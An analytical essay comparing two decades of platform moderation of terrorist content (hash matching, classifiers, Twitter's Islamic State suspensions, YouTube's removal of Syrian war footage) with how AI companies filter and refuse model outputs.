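# What two decades of moderating terrorist content teach about AI output safety

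## How platforms and AI companies decide what to block

Content moderation means deciding what an online service will carry and removing or restricting the rest. On early bulletin boards, administrators from the community did this by hand. *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, describes how the large platforms outgrew that practice and came to rely on automated tools. They did so because of the volume of material. *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, by Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells, reports that users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute and that Facebook removed over 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022.

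Terrorist and violent extremist content is material that promotes, incites or assists terrorism or ideologically motivated violence. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about exactly what this includes. For most of the past two decades, they argued about hosted content, which users upload and platforms store and show to others. AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have added generated content, which is text, images, audio or video that a model produces in response to a user's request.

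Platforms have moderated terrorist content for about two decades, and much of that experience is documented in detail. Which of its lessons apply when a company moderates what its own model generates instead of what users upload?

The two kinds of company work through similar stages, though they start from different objects.

| Stage | Platform | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writes rules, collects fingerprints of banned files, trains classifiers | Writes rules, filters training data, trains the model to refuse |
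| First check | Compares the upload with banned files and scores it | Scores the user's request |
| Second check | Sends doubtful items to human reviewers | Scores the model's answer, and may steer or stop it |
| Penalty | Removes the item or suspends the account | Warns the user or closes the account |
| Redress | Hears appeals against removals and suspensions | Hears appeals against bans |

### What happens to an upload

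A platform starts with the files its reviewers have already banned. For each one, it keeps a hash, a short digital fingerprint that lets software recognise a copy without storing the file. When a user uploads a picture or video, the software computes the file's hash and compares it with the stored ones.

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains the two main types of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so it finds only exact copies, with a negligible error rate. A perceptual hash stays similar when the picture or sound changes slightly, so it can also find near-copies. In Ofcom's simplified example, the software turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is brighter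 or darker than the average, and the resulting row of 25 digits is the hash.

To compare two pictures, the software measures the distance *d* between their hashes and declares a match if *d* is no greater than a chosen limit, ε. With the 25-digit hash, the distance could be the number of digits that differ, so a limit of two would match a copy that differs in one digit but not one that differs in four. The method compares whole images without identifying what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

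Matching works only on material that somebody has already found. Companies can match more of it by pooling their hashes, chiefly through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body whose members each decide what to do about a match. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) describes a match as a way to flag an item for review under the company's own rules. Some companies go further. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets its software act on a new item that matches a banned one or comes very close, according to its *How enforcement technology works* (2022).

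New material requires a different tool, the classifier, which is a program trained to score how likely an item is to break a rule. People label a large set of examples, and the program learns the statistical patterns that separate the groups and uses them to score new items. Macdonald and colleagues report that Facebook has used a classifier on posts that may signal support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. The company also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks an item or sends it for review. At Meta, one model estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or pass it to a person.

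Classifiers have weaknesses that matter a lot for terrorist content. Their training examples come from one period, but groups and slogans change. Classifiers also handle irony and dialect badly and struggle to tell what a speaker intends, though most definitions of terrorist content depend on intent. Macdonald and colleagues write that, for these reasons, most classification tools only flag items for human moderators.

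Meta's *How review teams work* describes how posts are sorted into queues for human review. Posts that need context go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, and the hardest go to specialists. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" in each area where newer AI systems consistently outperform the company's existing methods in tests. People will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Users can also appeal against the removal of a post, including one removed under the terrorism rules, although Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* makes an exception for "extreme safety concerns".

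### What happens to a request

An AI company can intervene earlier, because it builds the system that produces the content. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google Research, describes the options. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, which limits what the model can produce. They can also train the model further to adjust its behavior. Finally, they can add separate classifiers as filters. An input filter stops a harmful request before it reaches the model, and an output filter stops a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Filters are the quickest to change, because retraining a model takes time and new data.

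The further training produces refusals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The model should still answer factual, historical and educational questions about violence, leaving out operational detail. A trained refusal has no threshold that an engineer can raise or lower. The model writes a refusal the same way it writes any other answer, and changing this behavior requires more training or new standing instructions.

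AI companies' filters have thresholds. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes filters that are themselves versions of Claude. Several can monitor a conversation at once, each for a different type of harm. When one detects a problem, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. OpenAI runs comparable checks on requests, answers and uploaded files. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, these checks usually lead to a warning or a blocked response, and only rarely to a ban.

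Users may not notice some of these interventions, because a steered answer looks like an ordinary one, while a platform's user can see that a post is gone. Anthropic faced complaints about this in June 2026. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company promised to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns.

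Account enforcement is the last step and the one most similar to what platforms do. At OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations or accounts, which trained staff then review. The staff consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because a message that is harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern. They can close the account and any others the user has, and notify the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal.

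Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3 percent of appeals succeeded, and the company reversed roughly one ban in 850. The reversal rate does not measure how often bans were wrong, because few of the people banned appealed, and some of those who did not may have had a good case. The bans also cover every sort of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

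### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A false positive is an item that the system flags even though the rules allow it. On a platform, false positives lead to over-removal, the loss of legitimate posts. The equivalent in an AI model is over-refusal, when the model refuses requests that its developer's rules permit. A false negative is a violation that the system misses.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Meta illustrates this with a misleading headline about public health, a screenshot of it, and a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A system that matches loosely enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the true version, while a stricter system keeps the true version but may miss the screenshot. Better technology can reduce both errors, but for any given system the company still has to choose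 where to set the threshold.

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking a post down, and acknowledged that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff". By its own account in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta then halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content (its estimated share of all views) stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. But violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent at the end of 2024 to 0.09 percent, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such material and partly to its own effort to make fewer mistakes, so it is unclear from these figures how much the new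 threshold contributed.

The number of each kind of error also depends on how rare violations are, and the effect is often counterintuitive. Suppose users upload 10 million items and 1 in 10,000 breaks the rules, which gives 1,000 violations and 9,999,000 permitted items. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the permitted items would make 950 correct removals and about 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 9 percent of its removals would be correct.

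Engineers call that last figure precision, and the share of violations caught recall. If *p* is the share of uploads that violate the rules, *r* the recall and *f* the share of permitted items wrongly flagged, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, even if *f* is small. For a rule that 1 upload in 100 breaks, about 91 percent of the same classifier's removals would be correct.

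A company can respond by having people check what the classifier flags, by raising the threshold, or both. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 95 percent of both violating and non-violating items, and a higher threshold lowers recall to 80 percent but reduces wrong flags tenfold, to 0.01 percent.

| Arrangement | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Violations left up | Removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
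| Classifier alone | 950 | 10,000 | 50 | 9% |
| Classifier, then human review | 900 | 500 | 100 | 64% |
| Higher threshold alone | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | 44% |
| Higher threshold, then human review | 760 | 50 | 240 | 94% |

Review helps a great deal, but someone has to check nearly 11,000 items, which takes more than 180 hours at one minute each. Reviewers also make mistakes in both directions, so some real violations stay online. The higher threshold reduces the number of flagged items to about 1,800, but it leaves four times as many violations online as the original classifier did. Choosing between 240 missed items and 10,000 wrongful removals requires a judgement about harm and free expression.

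Announcements about detection tools often leave out how rare the target is. In February 2018 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, publicised a classifier for Islamic State videos. It claimed in *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* that the tool detected 94 percent of the group's propaganda and would send only 50 of a million randomly selected videos to human review. If those 50 videos are all innocent, the tool wrongly flags 0.005 percent of innocent videos. With these detection and error rates, about 65 percent of the tool's flags would be correct if 1 upload in 10,000 were Islamic State propaganda, but fewer than 2 percent would be correct if it were 1 in a million.

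Meta now publishes a precision figure for its platforms as a whole. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, and the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives around 91 and 92 percent for the end of the first half of 2026. These averages cover all of Meta's rules, including some that users break far more often than the rules on terrorism, so precision for terrorist content could be much lower or higher. A low error rate can also still mean many wrongful removals. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in a quarter, but 0.1 percent of 100 billion is 100 million.

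The same arithmetic applies to a filter on requests to an AI model when harmful requests are rare. Counting the errors is harder, though, because a model can answer the same request in many acceptable ways, whereas a post in principle either breaks a rule or does not. Hao and colleagues see this lack of a single right output as the main obstacle to measuring safety in generative systems.

### The kinds of terrorism-related material

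A classifier can only be as clear as the rule it applies, and rules on terrorist content have to distinguish between materials that often contain the same words and pictures.

Propaganda is material that a violent group or its supporters spread to promote the cause, whether or not it asks anyone to do anything. Incitement goes further and advocates violence. According to Macdonald and colleagues, the European Union's regulation on terrorist content covers both direct incitement and indirect incitement, such as glorifying attacks, but only where the material creates a danger that someone may commit an attack. The regulation separately covers threats, soliciting people to commit or contribute to an attack, and inviting them to take part in a terrorist group.

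Praise expresses approval without necessarily calling for action, and a company's rules against it can go further than the law. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy covers groups and people on the company's own list. It bars users from justifying a listed group's violence, celebrating it as an achievement or expressing a wish to join, and Meta does not have to show that a post endangers anybody to enforce these rules.

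News reports name the same groups as propaganda does and may use the same footage. Meta allows such reporting, as well as neutral discussion and condemnation. A post may report that al-Shabaab has claimed an attack in Somalia, or argue that al-Qaeda is now less of a threat than Islamic State. But users must make their purpose clear, and Meta removes posts by default when it is unclear. This heavily affects people who post raw footage with little or no caption. Meta also treats quoting a listed group's statement without comment as support for the group.

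A video that fighters filmed as propaganda can later serve as evidence to convict them. The EU regulation exempts material shared with the public for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism. It does not list evidence as a separate purpose, so an archive of war footage has to qualify under one of those five. Hash matching cannot distinguish these uses, because a propagandist, a reporter and an investigator may all upload an identical file.

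Operational help makes an attack easier to carry out. It includes instructions for weapons and, in EU law, other "specific methods or techniques" if someone supplies them for the purpose of a terrorist offence. Macdonald and colleagues give the example of training material on secure communication, which is terrorist content only when it serves that purpose. Platforms treat operational help as one prohibited category among several, while for AI companies it is the main concern. Purpose is harder to judge from a chatbot request than from a post, because a post usually comes with an account, a caption and an audience. A request may be a single sentence that either a history student or a would-be attacker could type.

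## Twitter's suspension of Islamic State accounts

According to *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (Berger and Perez, 2016), jihadists online gathered mostly on message boards until about 2012. Sympathisers ran the boards, so no outside company checked the posts. Video sites and social networks had rules against violent material, but they generally enforced them only after a user flagged something.

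In May 2008 Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the US Senate's homeland security committee, wrote to Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of YouTube's owner, Google, asking him to remove every video that al-Qaeda and similar groups had produced. Lieberman thought this would be straightforward because many of the videos carried a group's logo. According to UPI (2008), YouTube replied that most of the videos his office had flagged did not break its rules. BetaNews' *YouTube answers Sen. Lieberman's request to remove terrorist videos* (2008) quotes the company's defence of "everyone's right to express unpopular points of view".

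According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Lieberman Responds to Google*, YouTube took down about 80 videos for gratuitous violence, which Lieberman called a start but not enough. In September the company added a rule against inciting violence, but it still would not remove a video just because a terrorist group had made it. Levy (2008), in *Lieberman Takes on Terrorism Videos on YouTube*, therefore called the outcome a partial victory. The two sides disagreed about whether to judge a video by what it showed or by who had made it. A rule about authorship is easier to enforce against a group that signs its work, but it also covers videos that contain no violence or incitement.

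### From user reports to mass suspension

Islamic State, which seized large parts of Iraq and Syria and declared a caliphate in June 2014, relied heavily on Twitter to reach the public. Its fighters and supporters were easy to find there. Conway, Khawaja and colleagues (2018) recall in *Disrupting Daesh* that Twitter accurately recommended other such accounts to anyone who found one. The company suspended some official accounts that summer and began suspending supporters in large numbers in September. But as late as February 2016, Abutaleb (2016) reported in *Twitter suspends over 125,000 accounts for 'promoting terrorist acts'* that Twitter had said it took down accounts only when other users reported them.

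That month Twitter published its first total, more than 125,000 suspensions since mid-2015. Twitter's *An update on our efforts to combat violent extremism* (2016) reported a further 235,000 six months later. Twitter suspended about 377,000 accounts in the next half-year and was increasingly using software to find them, according to Reuters' *Twitter Banning More Users for Advocating Religious and Political Violence* (2017). The numbers then fell to 299,649 in the first half of 2017 and 274,460 in the second, bringing the total since August 2015 to 1,210,357. In the second half of 2017, Twitter's own tools flagged 93 percent of the accounts it suspended, and government reports accounted for less than 0.2 percent.

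These totals are a poor measure of how many people saw propaganda. One person could open dozens of accounts, and 74 percent of the accounts Twitter closed in late 2017 had never tweeted. Those accounts had no audience yet, although closing them may have prevented one from forming. The totals also fell, which could mean that supporters were giving up or that Twitter was finding fewer of them. Researchers had to study the network from outside to learn what the suspensions achieved.

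### What the suspensions did to the network

*The ISIS Twitter Census* (Berger and Morgan, 2015), commissioned by Google's think tank, was the first large study, and its data collection began just as the mass suspensions started. Berger and Morgan began with 454 accounts and gathered nearly 50,000 that those accounts followed. They removed bots and very popular accounts, then ranked the rest by how likely each was to belong to an open supporter. Manual checks suggested that about 93 percent of the top 20,000 belonged to open supporters. From these data and partial data on 1.9 million more accounts, they estimated that supporters had used at least 46,000 accounts in the autumn of 2014, though not all at the same time. The upper limit is less certain, and the study gives it as 70,000 in one place and 90,000 in another.

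By January 2015, Twitter had suspended only 678 of the 20,000 accounts, or 3.4 percent. The suspended accounts had tweeted an average of 46.6 times a day, compared with 14.5 for accounts still active, and had about twice as many followers. Many other suspensions, not captured in the 3.4 percent, probably hit people who had already lost an account and come back. Use of the Islamic State's main Arabic hashtag fell from about 40,000 tweets a day in September 2014 to under 5,000 in February 2015, and many of the remaining tweets were hostile to the group. Supporters were also devoting more than 8 percent of their online activity to promoting replacement accounts.

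Berger and Morgan had no measurements from before the crackdown, so they could not say exactly how much of the decline it caused. Still, the hashtag figures are hard to reconcile with the common objection that suspensions were pointless because users came back.

Berger and Perez tested that objection more directly. From June to October 2015, they monitored a list of mostly English-speaking accounts that an Islamic State supporter maintained to help other supporters find one another. Between late August and late September, about 1.8 percent of the accounts disappeared from the list each day, mostly because Twitter had suspended them. Without replacements, the list would have shrunk by about 40 percent in four weeks at that rate. Supporters replaced the accounts quickly enough to keep the network roughly the same size, whereas networks of active Twitter users usually grow.

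The researchers then examined four people who had repeatedly returned under the same display name. All four lost followers and became less active over the period. Two later stayed online for several days but did not come close to their earlier reach. Berger and Perez suggest that the users or their followers had become discouraged, or that the users were being more cautious. The sample was very small, and the researchers chose these four because Twitter had suspended them most often, so their losses may not be typical.

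Still, the result shows why a ban could hurt even when a new account took minutes to open: returning users had to rebuild their audience. But a user banned by an AI company has no followers to lose, and a new account restores most of what the old one offered.

Conway and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. Between February and April 2017, they used software and human analysts to find 722 accounts that supported Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadist groups, including the Taliban and the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS). They then recorded how old each account was when Twitter suspended it.

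| | Pro-Islamic State | Other jihadist |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the study | 722 | 451 |
| Suspended within 5 days of creation | over 25% | under 1% |
| Suspended within 70 days of creation | about 65% | under 20% |
| Suspended by the end of the study | 63% | 36% |

The real gap was probably wider, because Twitter closed some pro-Islamic State accounts within minutes, before the researchers could record them. But the second group included only accounts the researchers had found, which may not represent other jihadists on Twitter.

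Among accounts that Twitter had not yet suspended, the median pro-Islamic State account had 14 followers, and the median account of other jihadists had 13 times as many. The median for pro-Islamic State accounts was 177 in Berger and Morgan's 2014 sample, but the two studies selected accounts differently, so the drop is approximate. A general decline in Twitter's popularity cannot explain the gap between the groups in 2017, because it would have affected both. Islamic State's military defeats could explain part of the gap, because they affected its supporters much more than other jihadists.

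The suspensions did not stop the group from using Twitter to distribute links. On 3 April 2017, the researchers found 153 accounts that posted links to that day's official propaganda, nearly all of them pro-Islamic State. Only 35 percent were still active by midnight the following day, but supporters had opened a similar number of new accounts to distribute the next batch. Supporters could no longer build a community on Twitter, but they could still use it for about a day at a time to send people elsewhere.

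### The move to Telegram

Most supporters regrouped on Telegram, a messaging app that also lets users broadcast to unlimited numbers of followers through public channels. Telegram introduced the channels in September 2015, and Islamic State opened one within four days. By the end of that year, the group had moved all its media distribution there and thousands of supporters had followed, according to CREST, a British research centre on security threats. Twitter's suspensions were only part of the reason for the move, because the channels also attracted people to Telegram.

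Islamic State reached fewer people on Telegram than on Twitter. When Telegram began blocking the group's public channels after the Paris attacks of November 2015, the official Arabic channel had just over 16,000 followers and the official English one had 2,021. Berger and Perez quote a supporter who urged others to return to Twitter and Facebook, saying that hardly anyone from the general public would follow a channel on Telegram.

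Telegram removed Islamic State material for years but did not dislodge the group until 21 and 22 November 2019, when it acted with Europol, the European Union's police agency. Telegram reported removing 2,096 "terrorist accounts and bots" on 22 November and 2,959 the next day, compared with the usual 200 to 300 a day, according to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*. It had removed more, 3,276, on a single day in December 2018, with much less apparent effect.

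CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* suggests why. The study analysed 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups and compared the 2019 operation with an earlier Europol action in October 2018. The 2018 action had only a modest effect. After it, jihadists created 12 new channels, which lasted an average of 302 days. In 2019 they created 105, but these lasted an average of only 14 days because Telegram kept removing them. The 2019 channels had about 57 posts a day, compared with fewer than 5 for the 2018 ones, but jihadist activity on Telegram as a whole fell sharply and stayed low. The study attributes this decline to sustained pressure combined with offline police work, so the effect of the removals alone is unclear.

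Nearly half a year later, GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, reported that some supporters still had a presence on Telegram despite continuous pressure. Others moved again, to smaller services such as TamTam and Hoop Messenger. Some tried chat services built for blockchain developers, which Europol took as a sign of desperation, according to CyberScoop.

### Reach, displacement and violence

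Less reach on one service, displacement to other services and less violence are separate outcomes, so this evidence does not show in general that removals "work".

The evidence for reduced reach is strong. Several studies with different methods found that Islamic State supporters on Twitter had shorter-lived accounts and fewer followers, and the Telegram data show a lasting fall in posts after 2019. However, *Mapping the Jihadist Information Ecosystem*, a 2019 study from the British defence think tank RUSI, found jihadist content still widely accessible through mainstream social media and the open web. These findings are compatible, because determined users can find material that no longer reaches many people by chance.

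A 2023 study by Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, researchers at Meta, examined six occasions when Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations. It compared changes in the behaviour of those members' audience with changes among other users. On average, the audience consumed and produced less hateful content after the removals. The people closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash at first, but over time they too engaged less with such content. The study is better evidence about followers than a count of suspended accounts, though it covers only what they did on Facebook.

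Displacement is also well documented, and it extends beyond jihadists and people who have already lost their accounts. In 2024, French police arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, and the company announced that it would cooperate more with law enforcement. Many neo-Nazi groups that want to hasten society's collapse through violence then began moving to an encrypted, decentralised platform, according to ISD's *Telegram’s legal changes prompt migration of neo-Nazi accelerationist groups* (2024). An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could serve as a similar refuge for people banned by an AI company.

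How many people move to another service remains unknown. The studies of Twitter and Telegram counted accounts, posts and links but did not systematically follow individuals between services, so they cannot distinguish users who moved from those who lost interest. Audiences on the new services seem to have been smaller, but they may also have been more committed.

None of these studies measured violence. Conway and colleagues write that opportunities for radicalisation, recruitment and attack planning on Twitter have "probably" decreased. That is a reasonable inference from the collapse of the community there, but it concerns opportunities on one service, not the number of attacks. Measuring an effect on attacks would be very difficult because attacks are rare, and in the same years Islamic State was losing territory and police were pursuing its recruits.

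Suspensions could also either reduce or increase violence. Berger and Morgan expected them to keep graphic propaganda away from people who were not looking for it, including some already prone to violence. But they saw the remaining supporters talking increasingly among themselves, and worried that less contact with outsiders who might change their minds could speed up radicalisation. Suspensions can also deprive investigators of information, since 292 of the 20,000 accounts in the census had revealed their location in at least one recent tweet. The evidence so far supports the claim that removals reduced the group's reach, but not that they prevented attacks.

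### Why Islamic State was the easy case

Even Twitter's success in reducing Islamic State's reach may be hard to repeat, because the group was unusually easy to identify. Its supporters used its flag as a profile picture, repeated its slogans and linked to its official news agency. By April 2017, the software that Conway and colleagues used could detect, with very high precision and in any language, accounts that distributed official propaganda. Those accounts had the shortest lives of the pro-Islamic State accounts in the study. The longest-lived were accounts that researchers had found by hand, and these mostly tweeted about general news.

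The group also had few defenders. Berger and Morgan thought its extreme violence meant that acting against it raised few ethical dilemmas, but warned that the lines would be less clear in later cases. They were already less clear for other jihadists. According to a submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, a follow-up study found that Twitter had suspended 94 percent of pro-Islamic State accounts, but only 23 percent of those that supported HTS and 10 percent of those that supported the Taliban. The figures do not show whether Twitter failed to recognise these accounts or chose to leave them up. Both movements were fighting for control of a country. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and HTS led the offensive that overthrew Syria's government in 2024.

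## YouTube's 2017 extremism classifier and the record of the Syrian war

Twitter could recognise many Islamic State supporters by their flags, slogans and links. On YouTube, the same flag might appear in a recruitment film, a news report or a video by residents documenting the group's abuses. In 2017, YouTube introduced a classifier to find the propaganda. The Syrian war, one of the most heavily filmed in history, was still going on.

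Few foreign journalists could work safely in Syria after the uprising of 2011, so Syrians filmed the conflict themselves, including air strikes, the aftermath of chemical attacks, funerals and daily life under siege. The Benton Institute's *Erasing History* gives an estimate of 4 million videos about Syria on YouTube. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre collects evidence of abuses. About 95 percent of the videos in its database came from YouTube, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *YouTube Inadvertently Erases Syrian War Videos In Purge Of Extremist Propaganda* (2017).

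### What YouTube introduced and what it claimed

Google, YouTube's owner, announced the new tools in June 2017 under pressure from governments and advertisers. In March, major companies had withdrawn their advertising because it was appearing next to extremist videos, according to Middle East Eye's *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'*.

Google's *Four steps we're taking today to fight terrorism online* says that software had helped find and assess more than half of the terrorism-related material the company removed in the previous six months. Google promised to train new "content classifiers" that would work faster. It also acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that a video of an attack may be news when the BBC broadcasts it and glorification when somebody else uploads it.

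On 1 August, YouTube published early results in *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*. Of the violent extremist videos it had removed in the previous month, it took down over 75 percent before any person flagged them, and the number of such removals had more than doubled. By October the share was 83 percent, and staff had reviewed over a million videos to provide training examples, according to its *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online*.

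Both percentages are proactive rates, which measure how often software found a removed video before any user did, not whether the video broke the rules. Suppose a platform correctly removes 400 videos, 300 of which its software found first. The proactive rate is 75 percent. If the software also wrongly removes 200 videos that nobody had reported, the rate rises to 83 percent. YouTube's increase may have come entirely from better detection, but from the rate alone we can't tell whether mistakes contributed to it.

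YouTube separately claimed that its systems were in many cases more accurate than humans at flagging videos that needed to be removed. It gave no error rate and did not specify which humans. Google had written in June that many flags from ordinary users were inaccurate, while its trusted expert flaggers were right over 90 percent of the time, so the comparison could be a high or low standard depending on which group YouTube meant.

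It is also unclear how often people made the final decision. YouTube told Middle East Eye that the software only flagged videos and that trained staff then decided. But a spokeswoman said the software might remove some videos automatically, according to The New York Times' *YouTube removes videos showing atrocities in Syria*.

Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* recounts that YouTube openly relaxed human review in March 2020, when the pandemic kept reviewers at home. The company acknowledged that it was removing more material that might not break its rules as a result, according to AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021).

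### Why witnesses' films resemble propaganda

A classifier learns what to look for from its training examples, and *Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, 2019) points out that outsiders have had no access to the examples platforms use. Nobody outside YouTube can therefore say which features its software learned. Armed men, explosions, bodies and black flags are obvious candidates, but all of them also appear in films by witnesses. Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that AI is "notoriously context-blind", in a report that the Taipei Times (2020) republished.

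Islamic State's film of the murder of the American journalist James Foley shows the difficulty, because much of the same footage was used for different purposes. The group used it as propaganda. According to Al Abdallah, American officials analysed the YouTube video and noted that the killer was left-handed and had a British accent, which helped Britain to identify him. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, had an edited copy on YouTube that the public could not see, and he received a notice about it in August 2017.

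Some of the mistakes are harder to explain. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, temporarily lost about a dozen videos. Three were aerial films released by the Pentagon, none of them graphic. Some of Airwars' videos were also on US Central Command's page, where YouTube left them up. The outcome evidently depended on more than the footage, perhaps on the account or on which reviewer saw the video.

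Human review did not reliably correct such mistakes, because reviewers often had the same footage as the classifier and just as little context. When Middle East Eye appealed against the removal of a video that appeared to show Egyptian soldiers killing prisoners without trial, YouTube reviewed the video again and upheld its decision.

YouTube's penalties magnified the effect of each mistake. YouTube could remove a channel and all its videos after three strikes in three months. The software also examined old videos, so a channel could get all three in quick succession for videos posted years earlier. Even a very low error rate could therefore remove a large archive. The Shaam News Network, a prominent Syrian outlet, had nearly 400,000 videos on its channel, and one wrongful strike per 130,000 videos would produce about three.

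A YouTube spokesperson said reviewers were right "the vast majority of time". That could be true even though, as activists reported, whole archives disappeared. Because extremist videos are a tiny share of all uploads, a low error rate could still mean many wrongful flags.

### What disappeared and what came back

Published counts of the closed channels differ by a factor of five. According to an Associated Press report in Arab News, *History of Syria's war at risk as YouTube reins in content* (2017), Hadi Al Khatib, a founder of the Syrian Archive, reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had closed about 180 channels connected to Syria since June. Two months later, The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) reported that 900 groups and individuals had been shut down. The Benton Institute also reports about 900 channels closed,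 all within a few days.

The larger number probably comes from a misreading of how many groups Al Khatib had checked. The smaller one, a fifth of the groups he reviewed, is better supported, though it covers only channels the Syrian Archive knew about.

Counts of videos vary even more, because they cover different periods and different kinds of loss.

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
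| Arab News, September 2017 | About 400,000 videos | Restored along with about 20 channels |
| Arab News, September 2017 | About 150,000 videos | Still awaiting a decision from YouTube |
| Al Jaloud and colleagues, May 2019 | At least 206,077 videos | Films of rights violations that became unavailable on YouTube from 2011 onwards |
| Human Rights Watch, 2020 | 361,061 of 1,748,358 videos (21%) | YouTube videos in the Syrian Archive's collection that were no longer online |
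| Human Rights Watch, 2020 | 650,357 items | Material that social media companies restored with help from Mnemonic, the Syrian Archive's parent organisation |

None of these figures isolates the classifier's effect. The 2019 count begins six years before YouTube introduced the classifier, and the 2020 share includes videos that users deleted or made private. In Mnemonic's similar archive for Yemen, 14 percent of videos were missing from YouTube. Syrian videos therefore disappeared more often, but the reason is unclear from this comparison.

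The 650,357 restored items are the strongest evidence of wrongful removal, because the companies themselves reversed those decisions. But the total is higher than the number of videos they misjudged. When YouTube closed a channel over three videos, it also removed thousands of others, and it restored them all when it reopened the channel. Shaam's channel alone may account for most of the 400,000 videos restored by September 2017.

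The groups that lost channels included some of Islamic State's most determined opponents. Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, an activist group from Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, documented the jihadists' abuses. YouTube deleted its account, but the group recovered it with the Syrian Archive's help. The Qasioun News Agency temporarily lost more than 6,000 videos. YouTube had cited one of them, about fighting between government and opposition forces, for "spreading violence".

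Bellingcat's losses are less clear. Higgins told The New York Times about two warnings, while The Intercept lists a Bellingcat channel among those YouTube shut down.

The Syrian Archive, which had six staff and a budget of $96,000, partly from Google, kept its own channel. But Al Khatib told The Intercept that his team now spent all its time checking deleted accounts and asking YouTube to restore them, and that YouTube sometimes deleted the same material again a few days later.

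User reports were already leading platforms to remove evidence before 2017, and the classifier increased the speed and scale of these removals. Supporters and opponents of the Syrian government reported one another's videos, and YouTube closed some channels as a result. In January 2014 a photographer named Abdulsalam posted pictures on Facebook of a barrel bomb attack on a bakery near Aleppo. Facebook removed them seven months later because users had complained about the gore. By then Islamic State fighters had burned his office and the hard drive that held his copies.

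Wrongful removals also affected people outside Syria. *Caught in the Net* lists lost YouTube videos from the wars in Yemen and Ukraine, and describes three cases from Facebook. In one, Facebook removed a group called "Independence for Chechnya!" in 2017 under its rule against terrorist organisations, although the company's training manuals listed the Chechen separatist republic as permitted. Facebook admitted the error.

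Kurdish activists said Facebook repeatedly deleted posts that did not break its rules. The company banned praise of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group, but allowed criticism of it. Supporters of an independent Kurdistan do not necessarily support the party. Facebook also removed an Emirati journalist's satirical picture of Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, under a rainbow flag. The company had instructed its moderators to remove most images of known terrorist leaders.

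Al Jaloud and colleagues use the Facebook cases to argue that machines cannot consistently tell extremism from activism or satire about it. None of the cases clearly shows a machine making the final decision, so they do not establish this. They are better evidence that a rule about names and faces produces mistakes even when people apply it.

### Why the footage mattered

The International Criminal Court issued its *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, two weeks after YouTube announced its early results. The court accused him of responsibility for 33 killings in seven incidents in or near Benghazi. For every incident, the judges describe video from social media in which al-Werfalli shoots prisoners or appears to order others to do so. The last video, which shows 20 people dying, appeared on 23 July 2017, nine days before the prosecutor applied for the warrant.

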